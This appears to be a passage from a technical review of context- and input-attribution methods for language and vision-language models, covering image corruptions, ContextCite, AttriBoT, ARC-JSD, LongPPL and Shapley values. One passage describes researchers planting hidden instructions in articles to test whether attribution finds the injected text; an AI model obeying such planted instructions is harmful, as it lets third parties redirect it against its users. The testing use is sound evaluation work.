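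Zhang and colleagues' results show that the ranking of replacements can depend on the model. Random patches scored 0.68 points higher than a black image on Qwen3.5-0.8B but 0.38 points lower on InternVL3-1B. Blacking out the most-attended patches scored highest on both models, at 1.50 and 1.18 points above the black image. Zhang and colleagues also report larger leads over TTIQ, of 2.05 and 1.74 points, but TTIQ is a separate method, so the comparison with a black image within their own method is a better test of the choice of corruption.

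Noise came last on both models, and on Qwen3.5-0.8B it did worse than using no visual score. Zhang and his co-authors suggest that noise disturbs every pixel, which may change token probabilities for reasons unrelated to the evidence. But nearly all of the deficit on that model comes from one benchmark, MME, where training with noise reached 69.04% and training with a black image reached 75.82%. Over the other seven benchmarks, noise averaged 62.67% and the black image 62.74%. Training used a fixed random seed and only 20 questions, so a single bad run could explain the result.

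Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models with PAPO. Masking random patches worked better than masking the most salient ones, as picked out by a separate vision model called DINOv2, even though the salient mask hides the objects that matter. Random masking scored 49.26% against 48.42% for the model with 3 billion parameters, and 60.86% against 60.47% for the one with 7 billion. The same training without the visual term reached 47.92% and 58.78%. They hypothesize that hiding whole objects teaches the model to attend to every object instead of the informative parts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the mask in Zhang's method follows the attention of the response itself, while DINOv2 doesn't take the question as input.

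They also varied the share of masked patches on the smaller model:

| Share of patches masked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40% | 48.78% |
| 60% | 49.26% |
| 80% | 48.87% |
| 100% | 48.51% |

The range is only 0.75 points. Zhang et al. also found that 60% worked best for their method on both of their models, so a moderate share seems a reasonable default for training. Wang et al. argue that using a fully black image rewards the model for attending to the picture whatever it shows. Training also collapsed sooner with a black image. The earlier model that can't tell the two triangles apart shows how this reward could arise, since it still scores 0.22 nats against a blank image.

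Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 50.36% with PatchSwap and 49.92% with random masking in this kind of training. But their nine benchmark scores for random masking match, to two decimals, those that Wang's team published for a version of PAPO. The scores appear to be copied from that paper rather than produced by a new run, so the 0.44-point difference could reflect any difference in set-up. Comparing two versions of PatchSwap is more informative. Removing the minimum distance between cells lowered accuracy by 1.72 points, to 48.64%, so a detail that a paper could easily leave out had a larger effect than the choice between masking and swapping.

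All of these experiments evaluate a corruption by its effect on training, but a corruption could produce useful training weights and still be a poor measure of what the model relied on.

### The same corruption on different questions

Tang and colleagues also ran a test that involves no training. They took 200 questions from each of nine benchmarks, kept the 906 that the model answered correctly with the original picture, and had it answer those again with a corrupted one. This measures whether the answer changes rather than the log-probability gap, but it shows how uneven the effect of a corruption is.

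| Corruption | Answers that became wrong | Answers that stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Random mask | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| PatchSwap | 61.8% | 38.2% |

About 290 answers stayed correct when the whole picture was replaced with black. The model couldn't have got these from the picture's content, so they must come from the question's text, knowledge from training or lucky guesses. With a random mask, an answer can also stay correct because the mask missed the relevant part or because the picture contains the same information twice. Yet the share of answers that stayed correct was only 4.9 percentage points higher than with a black image. Either the visible patches rarely contained enough to answer the question, or the mask disrupted the model in some other way.

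The researchers caution that a wrong answer may come from the loss of relevant evidence or from an artefact of the corruption, and that a stable answer doesn't show which evidence the model used. They conclude that the type of corruption alone isn't enough to tell whether a model should have changed its answer. Methods that assume heavy corruption should always change the answer and mild corruption never should will be wrong about a large share of individual questions.

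### Reacting to a strange input

A model may have trained on very few geometry questions with a solid grey picture, so its prediction in the ablated run may reflect both the loss of the diagram and how the model handles a strange input. This is the out-of-distribution problem, where "distribution" means the range of inputs the model trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues raised the same concern about shuffled and truncated text.

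Hooker and colleagues pointed out that when accuracy drops after a removal, one can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the shift to unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues credit them with the most concrete version of the objection but think the argument is incomplete. For one trained model, they say, the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced part of the input and the prediction changed. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about another model with different training.

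Their own objection concerns what readers take the score to mean. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the prediction depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random starting weights and the training settings. Their example is an imagined classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with a special mask token that never appeared in the training data. Every ablated run therefore has the same input, a lone mask token. The model's prediction for that input is largely an accident of initialisation, but it enters the importance score of every word in the dictionary.

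A blank picture could replace the removed image in a vision-language model. If one model predicts "25" for blank diagrams and another spreads its probability evenly, they will get different scores for the same triangle diagram even if they read diagrams equally well.

How strange an input is depends on how the researcher removes part of it. Hase's team trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on two classification tasks, with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five different ways and compared the models' accuracy. Since every method removed the same words, the team attributed any difference in accuracy to the method.

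- Blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with a mask token worked best.
- Cutting the tokens out of the text was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention, in RoBERTa's results on film reviews.
- Setting the tokens' vectors to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, in BERT's results on the same reviews.
- Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

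The poor result for plausible words is surprising, because those texts should look the most natural. Accuracy may be a bad measure of strangeness here. If "dull" fills the blank in "a truly ___ film", the sentence is ordinary and the classifier will label it correctly, but that label won't match the original one. A mask token doesn't add this kind of misleading evidence.

### Ways to reduce the problem

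One remedy is to also train the model on corrupted inputs. Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every example that kept its label and between 5% and 50% of its tokens. Average accuracy on intact inputs fell by only 0.7 points, accuracy on corrupted inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

The scores changed as well. One measure is the drop in the model's confidence when the most important tokens are removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, a search over random sets of tokens found an average drop of 55.8 points with ordinary training and 31.6 points with the added copies. Part of the original drop probably came from the unfamiliar input. However, the second model was also trained to predict the label from fragments, so the two models may work differently. Retraining is therefore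 unsuitable for finding out what an existing model relied on, because it changes the model being studied.

This is an even bigger limitation of ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test proposed by Hooker and colleagues. ROAR trains a new model on data with the supposedly important features already removed. The modified inputs are therefore familiar to the new model, but its accuracy depends on how much useful information is left in the data. If it learns to use other features instead, as the retrained classifiers of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did, accuracy stays high even though the original model relied on the removed feature. ROAR also evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it gives no score for a single response.

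Averaging over realistic replacements leaves the model unchanged and also helps estimate how much information a picture supplies. For the triangle question, triangles with different labels would be good replacements, but random photographs would be poor ones because the model would again receive an odd combination of inputs. A drawback is the amount of computation required, and Hase and colleagues found that the text version needed too much to use during training.

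Optimal ablation, from Li and Janson, instead searches for the least harmful replacement. They separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model's predictions. Deletion, in their sense, is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the arrival of false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or push it into a state that it never reached in training. To measure importance one wants only the effect of deletion, so they look for a single constant *a* that keeps the ablated predictions as close as possible to the full ones, on average over many inputs. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, this is

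$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_x, Q_{x,a})\big]$$

where *P<sub>x</sub>* is the full run's prediction for input *x* and *Q<sub>x,a</sub>* is the prediction with *a* in place of the removed part. The constant is the same for every input, so it can't reveal anything about a particular one. No other total ablation can have a smaller average loss. A random replacement amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution, and the average loss over those draws can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

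In the example with two triangles, the blank image's average KL score was 0.22 nats above the mutual information. Replacing the diagram with one chosen at random, which is the correct one half the time, gives an average of 0.88 nats, 0.51 above the mutual information. A replacement that made the model assign probability 0.50 to each answer would score exactly the mutual information, the lowest average possible for a total ablation. If such a replacement exists, the excess from the blank image and the random diagram counts as spoofing.

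Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated one internal component at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from setting the component to zero, 33.0% of that from using its average value, and 17.7% of that from using its value on another random input. By their argument, most of what those common methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components much like a carefully matched control, which replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this control was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for setting components to zero.

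These results are about parts inside a small network, and the method may be hard to apply to whole images or documents. Searching for the best constant for a whole image would cover a very large space, and the search needs access to the network's internals. The best constant also depends on the set of questions used to find it. The matched control is easier to reproduce, because a researcher can redraw the triangle with other side lengths without changing anything else.

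### Reporting a score under several corruptions

Since no single corruption suits every question, it makes sense to report several. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down the claim to be tested, such as "the model uses the side lengths in the diagram", and choose the corruption that comes closest to removing only that.
2. Add at least one blank replacement and one realistic replacement, because they fail in different ways. A blank may be strange to the model, and a realistic picture may mislead it.
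3. Give the full recipe for each: the colour, patch size, share of patches, blur radius or noise level, the image resolution, and whether token positions stay the same.
4. Repeat random corruptions with several draws and report the spread. If the score guides training, repeat the training run too.
5. Let the model write a few answers with each corrupted input. If it complains that the picture is missing, some of the gap comes from that.
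6. Report the scores separately. An average over corruptions would hide any disagreement between them.

The following invented numbers show the average gap on the answer tokens, in nats, for two models that answer the same geometry questions equally well.

| Corruption (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solid grey image | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| Another question's diagram | 0.40 | 1.30 |
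| Side lengths covered | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Model A appears to rely on diagrams more than twice as much as model B when the replacement is a grey image, but the order reverses when the replacement is another question's diagram. Perhaps model A's predictions change a lot when there is no drawing but depend little on which drawing it gets, while model B uses the side lengths. The scores with the side lengths covered fit this explanation, and redrawing the triangles with new lengths would test it further. Until then, a researcher can report that model B's answers are more sensitive to the particular diagram, but can't use the table to rank how much the two models rely on images in general.

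## Scoring documents and earlier text in a long prompt

A prompt may contain a whole Wikipedia article or dozens of retrieved passages. Removing all of this text at once shows only whether the response relied on any of it. To find which sentences mattered, researchers have to remove parts of the text separately, and the number of runs soon becomes hard to manage. A related task is to find the tokens in a long text that a model can predict only by using words thousands of tokens earlier.

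### Leave-one-out scoring

Call the parts of the context sources. They can be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. The leave-one-out score of source *s<sub>i</sub>* is the log-probability gap of the response *R* when only that source is missing from the context *C*, with the question *Q* unchanged:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Scoring sources by removing them one at a time takes one run on the full prompt and one ablated run per source. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used articles from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, that averaged 166 sentences, with 872 in the longest. Scoring every sentence of the longest article for a single answer takes 873 runs.

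A high score means that the source contributed to the response, which is different from supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the sentence contributed to the claim without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. Chatbots' citations are usually meant to be corroborative.

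The sum of leave-one-out scores also doesn't always equal the effect of removing the same pieces of text together. Suppose a document gives the triangle's two shorter sides in separate sentences. The model gives the answer "25" a probability of 0.90 with both sentences and 0.30 if one or both are missing. Each sentence scores 1.10 nats, but removing both also lowers the log-probability by 1.10 nats, so adding the scores counts the same drop twice.

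### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many sources at a time and works out their separate contributions by regression:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping each source with probability one half, and delete the rest.
3. Rescore the fixed response, or one statement in it, with the reduced context.
4. Convert its probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These can take any value, which suits a linear model better than probabilities between 0 and 1.
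5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for instance 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources that were present. Its weights are the scores.

For the fit, ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. With *n* subsets, it chooses the weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

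where *g<sub>j</sub>* is the log-odds of the response with subset *j*, *v<sub>ji</sub>* is 1 if source *i* was in that subset and 0 if not, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as there are sources. LASSO can work with fewer because most sources usually have almost no effect on a given statement. If only *k* of *d* sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as *k* log *d*. In one of the paper's examples, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response's probability, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The same runs can be reused to score every other statement in the response.

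A linear model fits the triangle document less well. If all four combinations of the two sentences are equally common and we ignore the penalty, each sentence gets a weight of 1.52, half of the total change in log-odds, which avoids the double counting. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.48 for "25" when only one sentence is present, and the true value is 0.30. A linear model can't represent that the sentences help only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few ablated runs out of the fit and checking the model's predictions against them, which would reveal errors like this one.

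The ContextCite paper tested its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the responses. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out scoring, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are a risky substitute for removing text.

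### Faster approximations

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept the leave-one-out score and looked for cheaper ways to approximate it. They combined four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | How it saves work | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Reuses the computation for all text before the removed source | 1.6 times faster, with almost no change in the scores |
| Hierarchy | Scores paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the best ones | A paragraph's score correlated 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores |
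| Smaller model | Scores the large model's response with a smaller relative | Correlation with a 70-billion-parameter model of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion |
| Pruning | Uses the smaller model to make a shortlist, which the large model then rescores | The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of those with unusually high scores |

For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, exact scoring takes 101 passes. The hierarchical shortcut takes 11 passes to score the paragraphs, then 21 passes to score the 20 sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, using a context one fifth as long. The total is equivalent to about 15 passes over the whole document.

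Together, the shortcuts can be more than 300 times faster than exact scoring. Scoring the sources then takes about one thirtieth as long as generating the response with the large model.

Using a smaller model is the most questionable shortcut, because the scores measure what that model relies on. A large model may have learned a fact in training that a small one can get only from the document. The correlations come from HotpotQA and could be lower on questions about well-known facts.

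Liu and colleagues compared methods by how well they identified the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores under the large model. ContextCite needed far more computation than AttriBoT to do equally well. But ContextCite estimates a source's average effect across many reduced contexts, so a test that treats leave-one-out scores as the correct answer puts it at a disadvantage.

### Jensen-Shannon scores for retrieved passages

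Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one sentence at a time, but compare the whole next-token distributions. Their method, ARC-JSD, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each response token and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(s_i) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_t(\cdot \mid C, Q),\; P_t(\cdot \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)\big)$$

In one example the model answered "A mosquito has two wings." The method picked out the sentence in the context that mentions "a pair of wings", and "two" was the response token with the largest divergence.

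The researchers tested ARC-JSD on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions combine several facts. They measured accuracy as how often the top-scoring sentence was one that the dataset marks as evidence for the answer. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the other methods tested, including ContextCite. The TyDi QA contexts averaged only 4.8 sentences, so a random guess would often have been right. HotpotQA and MuSiQue were harder, with averages of 51 and 94 sentences.

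Li and colleagues also report speedups of up to three times, but their table of theoretical computation overstates how much ContextCite needs. It counts 256 ContextCite runs as processing 256² (65,536) sentences, as if every context had 256 sentences. For a context of 94 sentences, each run keeps about 47, so 256 runs process about 12,000. ARC-JSD processes about 8,700. ContextCite with 256 runs therefore processes about 1.4 times as many sentences as ARC-JSD, not 7.4 times as the table implies. With 32 runs, it processes about a sixth as many as ARC-JSD.

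If no sentence scores above 0.02 bits (0.014 nats), the researchers recommend reporting that the model used no passage. That is more sensible than naming the highest-scoring sentence anyway, although scores could also all be low because two passages contain the same information. The cut-off applies to a sum over the response, so a long answer can exceed it more easily than a short one.

### Testing the scores

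Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests that have become common. One, the top-*k* log-probability drop, measures how much the response's log-probability falls when the *k* highest-scoring sources are removed together. A larger drop means the scoring method found more influential sources. With *k* = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out scoring, which tries removing each source in turn and so finds the one with the largest drop.

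The linear datamodeling score tests how well the sources' scores predict the response's probability when random sources are removed. The researcher draws new random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores in each subset, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probability with each subset. A value of 1 means the scores put all the subsets in the right order. For the four combinations in the triangle document, the value is 0.82 with either ContextCite's weights or the leave-one-out scores. The test uses only the order, so it doesn't detect that the leave-one-out scores count the drop twice.

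Both tests remove text and rescore the response, as the methods under test do, so an error that affects all removal methods affects the tests too. The tests can show that one method predicts the effect of deletion better than another, but not whether deletion measures the right thing.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example where such an error could arise: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Suppose the question is where John spends his time and the response is "In Boston." The deletion makes an answer that also mentions San Francisco more likely and "In Boston." less likely, so Charlie's sentence gets a positive score even though it contains nothing about John. Both tests would count this score as correct because they delete the same sentence and measure the same drop.

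An independent check needs sources whose role the researcher knows without relying on the method being tested, such as text the researcher planted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles, such as an order to begin the answer with certain words, and kept the cases in which the model obeyed. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it can find a single strong cause, but a planted command is probably easier to find than a fact that the model combined with others. Two of the test sets were also small, one with 20 handwritten attacks and the other with 22 computer-generated attacks.

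In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the planted text. The researchers then found that the model refused even without the planted text. The attack had not caused the refusal, and ContextCite's ranking was apparently right.

Human annotations are another outside check, and both AttriBoT and ARC-JSD use them. On HotpotQA, AttriBoT's agreement with the annotated sentences fell by only 10% at a 300-fold speedup. But annotators mark the sentences that support the correct answer, which may not be the ones the model used. If a model answers from memory, this test counts a method as wrong for correctly reporting that no sentence influenced the answer.

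### Finding the tokens that need distant text

Developers have long used perplexity to judge how well models handle long texts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), three studies found that a model's perplexity on long texts does not track how well it understands them. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), Fang, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging over all tokens. For example, if 1% of tokens depend on distant text and a model's loss on each of them rises by 3 nats, its average loss rises by 0.03 nats and its perplexity by about 3%.

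Their remedy, LongPPL, computes perplexity over only the tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, a reference model scores each token twice, once with all the earlier text and once with only a nearby chunk. Let *ℓ*<sup>full</sup> and *ℓ*<sup>near</sup> be the two losses, which are log-probabilities with the sign reversed. A token counts as a key token if

$$\ell^{\text{near}}_t - \ell^{\text{full}}_t > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell^{\text{full}}_t < 2$$

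The first condition is a log-probability gap of more than 2 nats, so the distant text must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second is a probability above 0.135 with the full text, which excludes tokens that are still hard to predict. A token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.80 meets both conditions. One whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a larger gap but fails the second.

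For a model *M* under evaluation, with *K* as the set of key tokens,

$$\text{LongPPL}(M) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \ell^{\text{full}}_{M,t}\Big)$$

Only the reference model is run without the distant text, so LongPPL measures how well *M* predicts the tokens for which the reference model needed that text. If *M* had memorised the document, it could score well without using the distant text.

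Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this concern with an experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They studied models that alternate full-attention layers, which can use any earlier token, with efficient-attention layers, which need less compute. When they limited the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens, LongPPL rose sharply in every such model. Limiting the efficient-attention layers in the same way made little difference. So these models' scores did depend on distant text, which reached them mainly through full attention.

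The survey reports a robust correlation between LongPPL and performance on long-context tasks. This doesn't hold for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing a chain of thought and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for LongPPL, depending on the length of the nearby chunk, and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning was short, so there may have been little distant text for the model to rely on.

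Key tokens are rare, which makes LongPPL unstable on single documents. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention*, LongPPL was sometimes extremely large for documents with fewer than 10 key tokens, so Qiao and colleagues excluded them, leaving 8,898 of 10,000 government reports. The remaining reports averaged 13,317 tokens, of which only 78 were key tokens. If a model's loss on one key token is 20 nats higher than it should be, LongPPL rises about 55-fold for a document with five key tokens, but only 29% for one with 78.

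### How often a short context is enough

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, asked how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They started with the last 32 tokens and added more until the model ranked the true next token first, with a probability at least 0.20 above the runner-up's. They hid the earlier text by blocking attention to it, so token positions didn't change. Across six datasets and three open models, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80% of cases, even in documents of about 7,000 tokens.

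This figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. It probably overstates how often short context is enough in general, because easy tokens are more likely to be included. It also depends on checking only the top token. When the researchers required the whole next-token distribution to be close to the full-text one, the last 96 tokens were enough in only 36% of cases in government reports, compared with 75% under the original criterion. Distant text often changes the probabilities of other tokens without changing the top token.

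Estimates of how many tokens need distant text vary widely because the criteria differ. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted a token if its loss fell at all when the context doubled. LongPPL's two thresholds are much stricter. The share in the table comes from the government reports in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention*.

| Criterion | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
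| Any drop in loss when the context doubles | Over 40% in almost all settings |
| More than 96 tokens needed for a correct, confident prediction | About 20 to 25% of tokens predicted correctly and confidently |
| Key token under LongPPL's two thresholds | About 0.6% in reports with at least 10 key tokens |

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also use tokens with negative gaps, which the reference model predicts better from the nearby chunk alone. They compute a companion measure, ShortPPL, over these tokens, again leaving out those that are hard to predict with the full text. Distant text doesn't help predict these tokens, so ShortPPL mainly reflects general language modelling.

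Vakilian and colleagues also wanted to find out which words in the vocabulary become more likely because of distant text, so that they could raise those words' probabilities during generation. Their long-short probability shift for a token *v* is a plain difference:

$$\text{LSPS}(v) = P_{\text{full}}(v) - P_{\text{last 32}}(v)$$

They prefer the difference in probability to a log ratio because logarithms magnify changes in very unlikely tokens. Setting a threshold on the difference avoids this problem, since every token it selects has a probability at least as high as the threshold in the full run.

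They compared the two scores on 5,153 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. They selected every token whose score exceeded a threshold and checked whether the selection included the correct token. The table gives results for the loosest and strictest thresholds.

| Score and threshold | Correct token selected and the most likely of those selected | Only wrong tokens selected |
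|---|---|---|
| Difference above 0.04 | 66.8% | 14.2% |
| Difference above 0.22 | 53.3% | 5.1% |
| Log ratio above 0.5 | 60.3% | 20.2% |
| Log ratio above 5.0 | 38.5% | 34.2% |

A stricter threshold reduced the share of passages with only wrong selections when the researchers used the difference, but increased it when they used the log ratio, because the largest ratios often belonged to unlikely tokens. The log ratio did even worse when they repeated the test without cutting off the least likely tokens. In the original test, they cut off these tokens in each run and replaced their zero probabilities with one in a million before taking ratios, which could explain part of the increase there.

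The comparison isn't evidence against LongPPL, because LongPPL's second threshold already excludes tokens with a low probability in the full run. Vakilian and colleagues think this problem may be the reason for that threshold. They didn't test a log ratio with a similar minimum probability.

The probability difference works well here, although it was the worst measure in the VPPO experiment on images. The difference between the tasks may explain this. VPPO ranked positions in a finished response to decide which ones to train on, and a large ratio at an unlikely word may be informative for that purpose. Vakilian and colleagues choose among candidates for the next word, where boosting an unlikely candidate can produce a wrong answer.

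## When a low score hides an input that was used

Removing an input makes a response less likely only if the model can't get the same information elsewhere. Another document may contain the same fact, the model may have learned it in training, or it may appear a few sentences earlier in the response. The score can then be close to zero even though the model used the input.

### Copies elsewhere in the prompt

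Suppose a prompt contains two identical documents, and the log-likelihood of a response is 3 nats higher with one of them than with neither. Removing either document leaves the log-likelihood unchanged because the other has the same text, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0. Removing both lowers the log-likelihood by 3 nats.

Leave-one-out scores can also be too high. Suppose two documents each contain half of a key, and the response reports a message that the model can decode only with the whole key. Removing either half lowers the response's log-likelihood by 3 nats, and so does removing both, so the two scores add up to twice the joint effect. The same double counting occurred with the triangle's two sides when each was in its own sentence.

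The table compares these cases with one in which two documents help independently. The first four rows show how much the response's log-probability rises, in nats, relative to a prompt with neither document.

| | Identical documents | Halves of a key | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A present | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only B present | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both present | 3 | 3 | 3 |
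| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each one raises the response's log-probability when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With identical documents, the first to arrive adds 3 nats and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1.5. With the halves of a key, the first adds nothing and the second adds 3, so each again gets 1.5. For *n* sources the formula is

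$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all sources and *v*(*S*) is the response's log-probability with only the sources in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those sources come before source *i*.

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect. But they are the same in all three columns of the table, so they don't reveal whether two documents repeat each other, depend on each other or work separately. For that, a researcher can compute the interaction:

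$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This value is −3 for the identical documents, +3 for the halves of a key, and 0 for the independent facts. For two sources, computing it takes one more run than leave-one-out scoring, in which both sources are removed.

The number of runs is a bigger problem with many sources, since ten sources already have 1,024 subsets. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) samples random orders instead, using 50 orders for contexts of about ten sentences, which takes around 500 evaluations. For ten sentences, its error bound guarantees only that the sampling error stays below 49% of the range of possible values with 95% probability. Actual errors are probably much smaller than this worst case, but the method could easily rank two sentences with similar values in the wrong order.

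Chen and colleagues report that leave-one-out scoring gives duplicated sentences scores near zero and that Shapley values are less affected. To save computation, they replace the language model with a small network trained on human labels of which sentences support an answer, so their Shapley values describe how useful a sentence is as evidence. Measuring what a particular language model relied on requires computing *v* from that model's own probabilities.

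ContextCite, which uses random subsets, also divides the credit equally among identical copies, but with more than two copies the weights add up to less than the joint effect. With five identical documents whose joint effect is 3 nats, removing one matters only if the other four are missing too, which happens in one random subset out of 16. If we ignore ContextCite's penalty and use log-probabilities instead of log-odds, each copy gets a weight of 3/16, or about 0.19 nats, while its Shapley value would be 0.6. The five weights add up to about 0.94 nats.

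### How often real documents repeat themselves

Long documents often repeat facts, for example by stating a chart's main figure in the text and again in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 154 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. In 19.5% of them, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the benchmark marks as evidence. An AI model annotated the questions, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 30–33%, although the correction depends on only 15 questions. In a larger sample, copies were more common in financial reports (54% of questions) than in tutorial slides (4%).

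The researchers then covered the marked region with a grey box and recorded whether the model's answer stayed correct. Each prompt had six pages, including one with a copy of the fact. In a second condition, they covered every copy they knew of.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with marked region covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
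| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41 to 56% of the correct answers, covering one region made no difference but covering all the copies made the answer wrong. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10% of answers, so the loss of the fact explains most of the effect. The samples are small, and every prompt contained a copy by design, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. They measure changed answers rather than log-probability gaps, but a copy should hide the effect of a removal in the same way for both.

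ContextCite had the same difficulty on the text-only model. When the prompt contained a copy, the marked block scored about a third as high as it did for facts that appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as that of a single block with a unique fact.

This matters for systems that use a removal test to make decisions. EVICT covers the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if covering the region doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL cited the marked region every time, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers when the fact had copies, compared with 16% when the fact appeared only once. Benchmarks can also hide the problem by leaving out questions with copies. DocAttriBench was built by masking regions to find the correct one. Of the original questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept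 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies.

The remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues automate this. A vision-language model writes down the fact in the marked region, a search finds other places in the document that might state it, and the model checks each one. Covering the regions found this way left 32 to 38% of answers correct on three models, compared with 20 to 24% when they covered all the annotated copies. Covering every block that contained the same number or phrase removed the answer even more effectively, but it covered three times as much area and disrupted more answers to questions about facts that had no copies.

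Another useful check is to keep one source and remove the rest. In the example with identical documents, either one adds the full 3 nats on its own, so it is sufficient but not necessary. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran both tests on WMDP-Cyber++, their set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly with all six passages than with none. The passage that scored highest under TracLLM, a removal method for long prompts, gave 86% of that improvement on its own, but removing it lost only 25%. The other passages apparently contained much of the same information.

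Neither test shows which copy the model used. If A and B contain the same fact, the results of removing A, B or both don't depend on whether the model used A, B or a mixture.

### Facts the model already knows

A fact in the prompt may also be stored in the model's weights, and deleting the text doesn't remove it from there. This limits the score. If the model gives a response a probability of 0.90 without a document, the gap can't exceed 0.11 nats, because a probability can't exceed 1.

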